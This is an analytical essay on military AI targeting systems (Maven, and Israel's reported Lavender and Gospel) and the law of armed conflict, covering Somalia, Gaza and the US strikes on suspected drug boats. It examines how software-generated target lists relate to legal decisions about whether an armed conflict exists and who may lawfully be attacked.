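The most detailed public description of Maven's target records is a draft training manual, *TM-40B* (2026), attributed to US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF). The manual comes from the *MSS Training Hub* (2026), a website presented as the work of the headquarters' data team but hosted on a commercial service. Both the manual and the site are marked as drafts, and their authorship is uncertain. They show what such a record might look like, but they are weak evidence of what the military uses.

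According to the manual, staff enter the following for each category of target on the commander's priority list:

- the type of target, its priority and the phase of the operation
- the approved method of attack and the desired effect
- restrictions under the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may attack
- the estimated harm to civilians and civilian property
- whether the target is time-sensitive, and when forces may attack it again
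- optionally, the surveillance task that should find it.

USAREUR-AF's *Concepts Guide TM40B Fires* explains that individual targets also need a location, with its source and a confidence level. A target is "confirmed" if at least two independent sources or a direct observation support it, and "suspected" if it has a single source. A "templated" target is one nobody has detected yet, placed where the enemy's usual tactics suggest it should be.

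Staff can also score targets from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including how important a target is to the enemy and how easily forces can reach it. None of the criteria is a legal test. Software can fill in the initial scores for an officer to check.

The entries on rules of engagement and civilian harm contain the legal material, and military lawyers share responsibility for them. Neither entry addresses whether there is an armed conflict with the group. The restrictions on a target might reflect a legal opinion on that question, but the entry would not show this. It could read "no additional restrictions" whether lawyers had spent months studying the group or nobody had raised the question.

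The manual's definitions also assume that there is an enemy. It sorts targets into facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organizations, and defines individuals by their importance to the "OPFOR", or opposing force. An al-Shabaab commander would fit that definition, but so would the leader of a gang too disorganized to be a party to a conflict, once someone had labeled the gang an opposing force.

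The software does not check whether an attack complies with the rules of engagement (ROE) either. According to the manual, "ROE compliance is a human responsibility, not a system function". Staff must complete certain fields, but the software accepts a fire mission even if the attack guidance field is empty or contains only a default value.

In Maven, commanders draw lines and zones on the map to show where their forces may fire. Maven records the issuing headquarters, approval authority and period of validity for each one, and changes its colour on the display as it approaches expiry. A finding that an armed conflict exists also has an author and a date, and can become outdated, but the manual's target entries have no equivalent fields for it.

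### What the public record can't rule out

Maven may have an entry about the existence of a conflict that these documents do not show. The Pentagon classifies the program's budget and has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years. Probasco left out details of the system because the military was still using it. The draft manual is for artillery and air-defence staff, and a special operations unit that hunts members of an armed group could use quite different records. During the Iran war, some press reports also described Maven as using automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, but did not explain which grounds.

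The evidence about automatic checks is somewhat stronger. If the manual is genuine, whoever wrote it expected the software to accept a record that no one had checked against the rules of engagement. A system that leaves this fairly concrete check to people probably does not determine automatically whether months of violence amount to an armed conflict. It could still store a lawyer's answer to that question somewhere that the public documents do not describe.

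### Where American lawyers decide

Another reason a target record might not mention the conflict is that American officials decide whether one exists long before anyone opens Maven.

The president needs a basis in US law to use force, either an authorization from Congress or the president's own constitutional powers. Government lawyers advise on whether the operation is lawful under US and international law. The president and the secretary of defense then approve the rules of engagement. Under these rules, a force can be declared "hostile", which allows troops to attack its members without first seeing them do anything threatening. In Wolf's terms, this declaration is legal qualification of a whole class of people.

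Legal advisers at military headquarters then review particular targets. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines how armed forces carry out their duty to take precautions at this stage. An adviser might object that a truck is civilian or that a bomb is too large for the street, but is unlikely to reopen the president's decision that the country is at war with the group.

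| Legal question | Who usually answers it | Publicly described entry in Maven |
|---|---|---|
| May the United States use force in this country? | The president, with legal advice | None |
| Is there an armed conflict with this group? | The president and senior officials, with legal advice | None |
| Which people or objects may forces attack? | Senior officials and commanders, through the rules of engagement | Restrictions under the rules of engagement |
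| Is this a valid target? | Targeting staff and legal advisers | Confidence level and validation |
| How much civilian harm is likely? | Targeting staff and legal advisers | Estimate of collateral damage |

A 2020 Pentagon directive makes the first two questions even less visible to operators. It requires forces to follow the laws of war in all armed conflicts, "however characterized", and to act consistently with the basic principles of those laws in every other operation. This is a sensible way to stop soldiers from ignoring the rules when the legal situation is unclear, but it also lets staff follow the same targeting procedure, including the estimate of civilian harm, whether or not there is an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, that procedure would leave out the requirement to kill only as a last resort.

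Maven's use in Ukraine shows how people can handle a sensitive legal question outside the software. From 2022, American soldiers used Maven to find Russian targets and sent Ukraine their locations, as many as 267 in one day. The United States did not want to appear to be fighting Russia, so it called the targets "points of interest", according to Kraus. The data packages sent to Ukraine usually contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Officials changed the name and limited the data, but the models could detect a Russian vehicle in the same way whether or not the United States was a party to the war.

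### How al-Shabaab became an enemy in American law

Al-Shabaab is an Islamist group that has fought Somalia's government since the 2000s. The United States has attacked people in Somalia since 2007, but for years it did not treat the whole group as an enemy in an armed conflict.

The American position starts from a law that Congress passed three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It authorized force against those responsible and those who had harboured them, which meant al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The executive branch later extended it to "associated forces", meaning organized armed groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its coalition partners. Al-Shabaab announced a merger with al-Qaeda in 2012, but American officials still said that the law covered only al-Shabaab members who also belonged to al-Qaeda. They justified other strikes as defence of American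 troops and their African partners. They gave this justification for a March 2016 attack on a training camp, which killed about 150 fighters by the Pentagon's count.

The State Department designated al-Shabaab a foreign terrorist organization in 2008, but the Obama administration did not decide until late 2016 that the group as a whole was an associated force. A program that took its enemies from the terrorist list would therefore have treated all of al-Shabaab as an enemy eight years before the government reached that legal conclusion.

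In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The declaration loosened the previous policy, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. "Area of active hostilities" is a term from American policy with no fixed meaning in international law, so the declaration did not determine whether an armed conflict existed.

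Somalia's government consents to the American strikes. While that consent lasts, it settles whether the United States may use force on Somali territory and keeps the strikes from starting a separate conflict between the two states.

Independent lawyers reach a similar result without relying on al-Shabaab's ties to al-Qaeda. RULAC recognizes a non-international armed conflict between Somalia's government and al-Shabaab, with the United States supporting the government. Al-Shabaab easily meets the usual tests because it has thousands of fighters, it collects taxes and runs courts in areas it controls, and the fighting has been heavy for years. The ICRC's approach to outside states also supports this result, since American airstrikes directly affect al-Shabaab's ability to fight.

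The two explanations could later give different answers about whether the United States is in an armed conflict with al-Shabaab. If Somalia's government and al-Shabaab made a lasting peace, and the government asked the United States to stop its strikes, then on the independent lawyers' account the conflict the United States had joined would be over, and it would no longer have permission to use force in Somalia. American officials might still argue that their own conflict with al-Qaeda and its associated forces continued. A database entry reading "armed conflict with al-Shabaab: yes" would therefore need to record which explanation it was based on.

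### What Airwars found

Maven's detection models reached an airbase at Baledogle, Somalia, in December 2017, before the Maven Smart System existed. The Pentagon had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined civilian harm before and after the models arrived. The analysis is for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, and The Intercept published it as Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the main figures, from which it is easy to calculate deaths per strike:

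| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. A few especially deadly strikes could have raised the rate, so its rise is weaker evidence than the rise in the total.

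These are minimum figures based largely on local reports. Airwars rates a report of civilian harm as "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and an American attack nearby is likely or confirmed, as The Intercept (2020) explained. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American operations killed 91 to 167 civilians over the whole campaign, while the US military has confirmed only five. Five deaths are too few to compare the periods, so the analysis has to depend on Airwars' count.

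The figures cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The looser rules of March 2017 and the delegation of approval to lower-ranking commanders could each have led to more strikes and more risk to civilians. The Intercept also mentions the growing use of private contractors. The comparison also does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones, because the new rules were in force for about nine months of the "before" period.

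It is also unclear how much the military used Maven in the "after" period. The special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. It later helped them find some people and vehicles, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom analysts had missed. But its detections were still wrong more than half the time. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI, so researchers can't compare strikes with and without it.

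The data count against the claim that Maven made the campaign safer for civilians. If it had greatly reduced mistakes, deaths per strike might have fallen, although looser rules could have hidden the improvement. The Intercept found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The analysis also describes a case in Syria where Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and severely injured a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, which the US military rejected. The AI had correctly detected a vehicle, but this could not establish whether the people inside were lawful targets.

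Strikes can also kill civilians when forces follow procedure. Pulitzer Center (2023) republished an Intercept report on a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. A Pentagon investigation acknowledged the deaths but found that the forces had followed standard procedures.

### Would the software have noticed a change?

The United States made its most important legal decision about al-Shabaab about a year before Maven reached Somalia. Until then, American lawyers had to show that a member of al-Shabaab also belonged to al-Qaeda or threatened American or partner forces. Afterwards, membership of al-Shabaab could be enough. The government changed its legal position without any sudden change in the fighting that a model could have detected. If Maven's models had already been in Somalia, they would have drawn the same box around the same truck before and after the decision.

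Counting strikes would also have been misleading. The United States announced no airstrikes in Somalia during President Biden's first six months in office in 2021, because the new administration had tightened the approval rules. Somali forces and al-Shabaab kept fighting, so a program that measured intensity by American strikes might have wrongly shown the conflict fading.

*US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command, which directs American operations on the continent, had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in the country by 3 December 2026, a record for a single year. This is strong evidence that the violence is intense, especially when combined with DeCamp's account of heavy ground fighting northwest of Mogadishu in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). But the second article also mentions reported strikes on the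 Somali branch of Islamic State, a separate and much smaller group. Lawyers would have to apply the organization and intensity tests to that group separately, or show that it was part of another conflict. If a program added up all the strikes in the country, those from the war with al-Shabaab could make a much weaker case for an armed conflict with Islamic State look convincing.

Maven probably holds the data needed to avoid this mistake. Its target and damage records could show when and where American forces attacked each group, and its surveillance feeds would capture some of the ground fighting. This data would be a better basis than news reports for measuring the intensity of the fighting. It would still be incomplete, because it covers only what American forces chose to watch and attack, and it would include any errors about who the targets were. Evidence that a group's leaders could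 discipline their members would have to come from other intelligence.

Outsiders would find it hard to check the result because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. ACLED records zero deaths when a report does not mention any, so a researcher who followed that rule and relied only on the command's announcements could record 106 airstrikes and no deaths.

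## Gaza: scoring membership once a conflict is taken as given

Maven's publicly described models detect vehicles, people and other objects in images. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used software for the harder task of estimating which residents belonged to an armed group.

Hardly anyone doubts that Israel and Hamas were in an armed conflict after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Hamas governed Gaza, and its military wing had brigades, battalions and specialist units, so it easily passed the organization test. The war that followed was far more intense than the fighting in Kosovo or Macedonia that judges had classified as armed conflict.

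Lawyers disagree about what type of conflict the fighting in Gaza was. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court treated the fighting with Palestinian armed groups as an international armed conflict and the groups' members as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. It held that soldiers should arrest them rather than attack them if they can, which may be more practical in occupied territory. In November 2024, judges of the International Criminal Court applied the law of international armed conflict to Israel and Palestine, partly because of the occupation, and the law of non-international armed conflict to the fighting between Israel and Hamas. The type of conflict can therefore affect whom soldiers may attack and when, even though all these judges found that a conflict existed.

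### The three systems as reported

Most of what outsiders know about the systems comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In it, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described three programs.

Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being active in the military wing of Hamas or of the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) explains that Lavender used "positive-unlabelled learning". The army gave the program a small set of people it had confirmed as militants and a very large set of people whose status was unknown. The program looked for what the confirmed militants had in common, then rated everyone else by their similarity to them. A book by the commander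 of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing phones or addresses, could raise a rating in such a system.

Officers set and changed the rating above which a person became a potential target. One told Abraham that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population.

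The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), these include tunnels, militants' family homes and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army reportedly attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. A retired Israeli chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished.

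The Where's Daddy system tracked people already marked as targets and alerted an officer when they entered their homes, where the air force could bomb them. One of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 names to the system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. Two sources said the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

Abraham's sources said that for junior targets they checked only whether the person was male, which took about 20 seconds. The Post's sources said checking a target from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. They also said the army had cut the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that some soldiers attacked with none. Practice probably varied between units and over time, and one of Abraham's sources thought the mass bombing of junior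 militants had lasted only a week or two.

### What the Israeli military denies

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces [IDF], 2024; last updated October 2026) rejects the claim that software selects targets. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. The IDF likewise told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" (*Expedient or Reckless?*, Opinio Juris, 2024). The IDF document says that a person's inclusion in the database is not enough to make them a target. It says an analyst must identify each target, an authorized officer must approve it, and a commander must decide on the strike after assessing the expected civilian harm.

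Parts of the IDF's account are compatible with the officers' accounts, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers described what people did. But the IDF contradicts the officers when it denies that it had a kill list or applied fixed limits on civilian deaths to a whole category of targets.

The evidence for some kind of scoring is fairly strong. Three people familiar with the systems described Lavender's scores to the Post. In a 2023 public lecture, a Unit 8200 officer called Colonel Yoav described a tool that ranked people and used a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The evidence about how officers used the scores is weaker because it depends on anonymous witnesses. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool that did what Where's Daddy reportedly does, but could not document when or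 where the army had used any of these systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that it is hard to establish what part such a system played in a particular use of force without inside access.

### What has to exist before anyone can score membership

The tool described in Colonel Yoav's lecture started from a list of "previously incriminated people", according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. So someone had decided that a group existed, and who its typical members were, before the program rated anyone.

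The list also determines who counts as a member of the group. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If so, the program had learned to classify such people as members, and raising the cut-off would not have solved the problem, because someone with exactly the habits of a civil defence worker could get a very high rating.

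In the West Bank, Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations as "terrorist groups". Human Rights Watch also worries that if the military used similarly broad definitions to train a targeting tool, the tool would reproduce them.

The army also had to decide that members were lawful targets. According to Abraham's sources, it had previously marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, a few dozen people whom staff could investigate individually. After 7 October it extended this to everyone in Hamas's military wing. That decision expanded the list to tens of thousands of people, and the army turned to automation because its staff could not investigate them all.

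One officer said that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". This confuses how much evidence is enough, which the cut-off determines, with what the evidence has to prove, which the law determines. When officers lowered the cut-off on a slow day, more people in Gaza became targets, although the change made no one a fighter.

### Who belongs to the fighting wing

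Hamas is a political movement and was also Gaza's government, so many people worked for it without fighting. The ICRC's "continuous combat function" test covers only people with a lasting role in the fighting. A recruit the group has trained and equipped to fight can meet the test before his first battle. Someone who only buys weapons or cooks for the fighters does not meet it, and a fighter who leaves for good becomes a civilian again.

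The United States takes a wider view. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* allows attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group. A membership list or an oath can show formal membership. Following the group's orders can show functional membership, and so can doing work for it that an army would give its own soldiers, including support work. An armed group's cook could therefore be a lawful target. The manual also accepts circumstantial evidence, such as a person's use of a safe house closed to outsiders.

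The IDF's published rule covers "members of an organized armed group" and people who directly participate in hostilities. It is closer to the American wording because it does not mention a combat function. The IDF does not explain how it defines a member.

One of Abraham's sources called membership "a vague boundary" and asked whether it includes people who help Hamas without a salary and people who used to belong. The law has at least partial answers. In the ICRC's view, a former member is a civilian if he has really left, and an unpaid helper's status depends on what he does. But an old phone contact could raise either one's rating, and a single number would not show which legal question was in doubt.

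When there is doubt, the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that rating a whole population creates the opposite presumption. This argument seems too strong if analysts use the rating only to decide whom to investigate, but it is fair if a high rating and a male voice are enough for a strike.

### What a 10 percent error rate means

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had classified 90 percent of them correctly, and the army then approved its sweeping use. If that rate held for all 37,000 people the system marked, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. The Lieber Institute, a centre at the US military academy at West Point, likewise writes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

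The 10 percent is a share of the people Lavender marked, not of Gaza's civilians. Those 3,700 people would be about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants. A program that scores 2.3 million people can therefore put thousands of non-members on a target list even if it classifies more than 99.8 percent of non-members correctly.

The true error rate could also have been higher than 10 percent. Officers sometimes used a lower cut-off, which would normally produce more errors. And the check reportedly measured "affiliation" with Hamas, so a police officer might have counted as a correct result.

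The share of mistakes depends heavily on how many members there are. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a state scores a million people in each of three regions.

| | Large, structured group | Small, structured group | Small, loose group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of members flagged | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Share of non-members flagged | 1% | 1% | 3% |
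| Members flagged | 18,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Non-members flagged | 9,800 | 9,980 | 29,940 |
| **Share of flagged people who are not members** | **35%** | **85%** | **96%** |

The software is equally good at telling members from non-members in both columns. The only difference is that the group is smaller in the second, which raises the share of mistakes from about a third to more than four-fifths.

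In the third column the software also performs worse, as it probably would with a loose group. Such a group may have no payroll, ranks or shared communications, so its members look more like their relatives and neighbours. The state would also have fewer confirmed members to train the software on. If the software still found 1,200 members, it could wrongly flag only about one non-member in 7,500 to keep mistakes to 10 percent of the people flagged, compared with one in 33 in the example.

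A sample check like the one in Gaza should expose a 96 percent error rate, but only if the staff can reliably tell who is a member. With a loose group, they may have little evidence except the contacts the program has already used. If they count anyone with enough contacts as a member, the program will look accurate whether or not it is.

### How a contact network can become an organization

Membership software could also distort the organization test. Suppose the police know of 30 men who have each carried out an attack. Nobody knows whether they worked together, but an official gives them a group name and enters them into the software as its known members. The software then finds 600 people with similar contacts and habits. One of them, a man who repairs phones, has links to 90 others and looks like a commander on the analysts' chart. A legal memorandum then cites a network of 600 members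 with a central coordinator as evidence that the group is organized enough to be a party to an armed conflict.

The reasoning is circular, because the 600 "members" come from the assumption that the 30 men formed a group. If engineers then add the 600 to the training data, the next run will probably produce an even larger network. A program that only ranks people by similarity would also produce a list of "members" from 30 men who had never met, since some people always rank highest.

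None of the investigations into Lavender reports that anyone used its output in this way. The danger is an inference from how such software works, though there is evidence for some of the steps:

- Colonel Yoav said that his unit starts with "original subgroups" and calculates their "close circle", which The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* explains as personal connections.
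- A former senior official told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and findings from people. A lawyer who relied on such a report might not know that software had produced the membership figures.
- RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

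People can make a similar mistake without software. Al Jazeera's *Did Israel know over 80 percent of those it killed in Gaza* quotes an Israeli intelligence source as saying that Palestinians "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". In those kill reports, being killed by soldiers became evidence that a person was a fighter.

Separate records can reveal the problem. The army keeps a classified database, whose existence it has confirmed, of the Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters it has killed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compares the database with the ratio of one or two civilians killed per fighter that Israeli officials had generally claimed in public.

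The IDF would presumably reply to the charge of circularity that its tools use only intelligence that analysts have already assessed, and "do not generate new intelligence". But a rating is a new conclusion even if all the data behind it are old. Contact data can still provide evidence of organization, for example messages in which someone gives orders and others report carrying them out. A chart of who knows whom is much weaker evidence, because families and football clubs also have well-connected members. The problem would hardly have mattered for Hamas, since there was ample other evidence of its command structure. It would matter most for a small, loose group, where the organization test is hardest to apply and, as the example suggests, the membership list is least reliable.

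### Whether better verification would help

Wolf uses the reports about Lavender and Where's Daddy to illustrate precautions armed forces could take to reduce mistakes, without assuming the reports are accurate. These precautions follow the five stages from legal qualification to location.

| Stage | Precaution | Reported problem it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Verify that the whole class is a lawful target, as armed forces must without AI | Counting civil defence workers as fighters |
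| Choice of method | Compare error rates, and use a slower human method if it is more accurate and feasible | Automating the search for junior militants |
| Choice of features | Measure how many civilians match the combined features, and require a closer match | Lowering the cut-off on slow days |
| Classification | Give reviewers time and training, and have them check something the software has not used | A 20-second check |
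| Identification and location | Require stronger evidence that the phone or face belongs to the target | Bombing a relative who has the target's phone |

Checking that a target is male adds a test, but it cannot catch a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a member. Wolf also suggests a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at some of the underlying data and judges whether the result makes sense, though this would take longer than 20 seconds.

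Under stricter standards, a military finds fewer of its real targets. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 percent of people who match every feature are real targets, but only half of the real targets match every feature. Accepting partial matches would find more of them but endanger more civilians. The law requires every "feasible" precaution, which Wolf takes to mean weighing the civilians a measure would save against the military disadvantage it would cause. Halving the errors would save many more civilians if two in ten flagged people are civilians than if one in a hundred is. If the error rate is extremely high and the operators do not correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

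These precautions could prevent many of the reported mistakes, but four of the five stages take the class of targets as given. Legal qualification comes closest to addressing whether a conflict exists, because it should include checking whether the group is organized enough to be a party to one. But Wolf does not analyse this stage in detail.

Reviewing targets one at a time would not show whether an armed conflict exists either. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the laws of war apply to each attack separately and so reveal almost nothing about the combined result of thousands of attacks. Ben Daniel is writing about the scale of the killing, but the same problem arises here because the existence of a conflict also depends on the violence as a whole.

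What counts as feasible depends on whether an armed conflict exists, because a commander may weigh civilian lives against missed targets only where the laws of war apply. So someone must decide that a conflict exists before anyone can ask what error rate is acceptable.

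## The United States boat strikes: a disputed conflict and a list of designated groups

Since September 2025, US forces have killed people on suspected drug boats, treating them as enemy fighters, although most specialists in the laws of war think the United States is not in an armed conflict with any drug cartel. By contrast, hardly anyone doubted that Israel and Hamas were in an armed conflict.

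The first strike, on 2 September 2025, hit a small boat in the Caribbean. President Trump said it was carrying members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Eleven people died, including two survivors of the initial attack whom American forces killed minutes later in a second one. The strikes then spread to the eastern Pacific, and in November the Pentagon named the campaign Operation Southern Spear.

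Three government watchdogs report on the campaign to Congress every quarter. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026) lists at least 19 boats struck and an estimated 56 people killed between April and June 2026, up from 12 boats and 40 people in the previous quarter. The watchdogs had to rely on public statements for these figures because US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, said it could not release a full account of its strikes.

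A strike in the Caribbean killed six people on 30 November 2026, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (Inquisitr, 2026) describes it as the 73rd strike the government had disclosed. Another strike on 5 December killed two more people and brought the Associated Press count to at least 248 dead (Inquisitr, 2026, *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean*). News agencies' counts differ slightly.

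Meanwhile, the Coast Guard has kept arresting suspected smugglers in the same waters. Between April and June 2026 it intercepted 25 shipments, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 suspects. During the same months the United States killed other suspected traffickers, treating them as enemies rather than criminals.

### The government's case and its secret legal opinion

Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, a federal court ruling on access to the government's legal advice, gives most of the dates on which officials acted:

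- 20 February 2025: Secretary of State Marco Rubio designates eight cartels as foreign terrorist organizations.
- 25 July: Trump authorizes military force against foreign criminal groups on the government's terrorist list.
- 5 August: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders strikes on suspected drug boats.
- 2 September: the first strike.
- 5 September: the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the whole executive branch, issues a written opinion on the strikes.
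- About 1 October: the administration notifies Congress that the country is in a non-international armed conflict.

The written opinion came three days after the first strike, but lawyers may have given the same advice earlier. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026), a brief for civil liberties groups that want the opinion released, cites a press report that the opinion recorded a decision a small group of government lawyers had already reached unanimously.

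Trump's first report to Congress, on 4 September, called the cartels terrorist organizations but did not claim an armed conflict, as Just Security's *Legal Flaws in the Trump Administration’s Notice to Congress* points out. The October notice did claim one, describing a conflict with "designated terrorist organizations" and calling three people killed in September "unlawful combatants", according to The Intercept (2025), which obtained a copy. According to the Associated Press text carried by Hutch Post, the notice said that Trump had found the cartels to be "non-state armed groups", had listed them as terrorist organizations and regarded their conduct as an armed attack on the United States.

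The notice presented the claim of armed conflict, the designation of the groups and the claim of self-defence as one set of presidential determinations. PBS reported that Pentagon officials could not give lawmakers a list of the groups involved.

The Justice Department's opinion is still secret, but Representative Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who was shown it, said it relied on the concept of a non-international armed conflict. He described two conditions: violence beyond what law enforcement can handle, and groups with a military-like hierarchy, plans and objectives. If this is accurate, the government's lawyers began with roughly the right tests, and the dispute is mostly over the facts. *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump's Claims* (Goddard, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that the premise of a conflict "derives heavily from assertions that the White House itself has put forward".

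According to The Intercept (2025), the opinion also appears to treat the drugs themselves as lawful military targets because selling them brings the cartels revenue. Even if that argument is correct, it presupposes an armed conflict.

In September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for withholding the opinion. ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) quotes his finding that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". The government may still be able to withhold it as confidential advice to the president. To decide whether it can, the judge ordered officials to list everyone who had seen the opinion, and on 27 October he refused to withdraw the order. By then he had a copy of the opinion, which was still not public.

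### The two tests applied to the cartels

The organization and intensity tests are hard to apply when the list is secret, because a lawyer has to apply them to each group separately. The president has reportedly directed the military to target 24 groups, which probably vary widely. The table uses the indicators from the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgments.

| Indicator | Evidence in favour | Evidence against, or missing |
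|---|---|---|
| Command | Tren de Aragua had a known leader, and the large Mexican cartels have senior commanders | Leaders may run a business without commanding a fighting force |
| Operations | A few groups have fought the armed forces of their own countries | No known operations against US forces |
| Logistics | Money, boats, recruits and smuggling routes | Most of this serves to move drugs |
| Discipline | Cartels punish disobedience, often violently | Little sign that leaders could enforce the basic rules of war |
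| Speaking with one voice | The ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, has negotiated with Colombia's government | No known negotiations or ceasefires with the United States |
| Frequency and spread of clashes | At least 74 disclosed strikes across two seas in 15 months | Only one side attacked |
| Weapons | Drones, missiles and warships | All of them American |
| Casualties | At least 248 dead | All on the boats, and divided among unnamed groups |
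| Displacement of civilians | No reported displacement | Nobody is fleeing a combat zone |
| State's military response | Eight navy and marine vessels in the spring of 2026 | The state's own choice, with no enemy attack behind it |

Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear*, an analysis by specialists in the laws of war, accepts that the ELN and the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels arguably qualify as organized armed groups. But it argues that almost none of the groups the United States is attacking meet the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, which requires parties to be "sufficiently organized to confront each other with military means". A gang can have a strict hierarchy for collecting debts and still be unable to plan a military operation.

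The evidence on intensity is much more one-sided, and it is the main reason most experts reject the government's claim. The cartels were not fighting the United States. Even the groups that have fought Colombia or Mexico for years directed their violence at those countries and at each other, and that violence can't establish a conflict with a third state. In the Kosovo and Macedonia cases, the judges had armed clashes to assess, with attacks by both sides, but there was no comparable fighting between the United States and Tren de Aragua on 2 September 2025.

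According to press reports in November 2025, the administration told Congress that the strikes did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits undeclared wars to 60 days, because the crews were too far away to endanger American personnel. That position is awkward for a government that must show intense fighting to establish an armed conflict, though it does not strictly contradict the claim that one exists, since "hostilities" has a different meaning in that statute.

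If there is no armed conflict, law-enforcement rules apply, and killing is a last resort. Under similar US naval guidance for drug operations, crews may fire warning shots and disable an engine, but they may use lethal force only to defend themselves or other US forces nearby.

According to Just Security's analysis, the first boat strike involved no war crimes because there was no war. On that view, the first missile was as unlawful as the second, which killed the two survivors, and all 11 deaths violated the right to life. Much of the public debate missed this point and focused on whether killing the survivors was a war crime, since the laws of war protect shipwrecked people.

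### The best arguments for a conflict

The ICRC considers motives irrelevant to whether an armed conflict exists, so the fact that drug trafficking is a crime does not rule one out. A non-international armed conflict can also extend to the sea, so the location of the strikes is a weak objection.

The government's most plausible legal theory is that the United States has joined its allies' conflicts. The New York Times described the opinion as covering the United States "and its allies". Colombia, for example, has fought the ELN for decades. Under the ICRC's approach, an outside state can become a party to such a conflict without much fighting of its own if its support directly affects the enemy's ability to operate. Destroying boats whose cargo funds the ELN's weapons might have that effect, although cutting off money affects the group less directly than bombing its fighters would.

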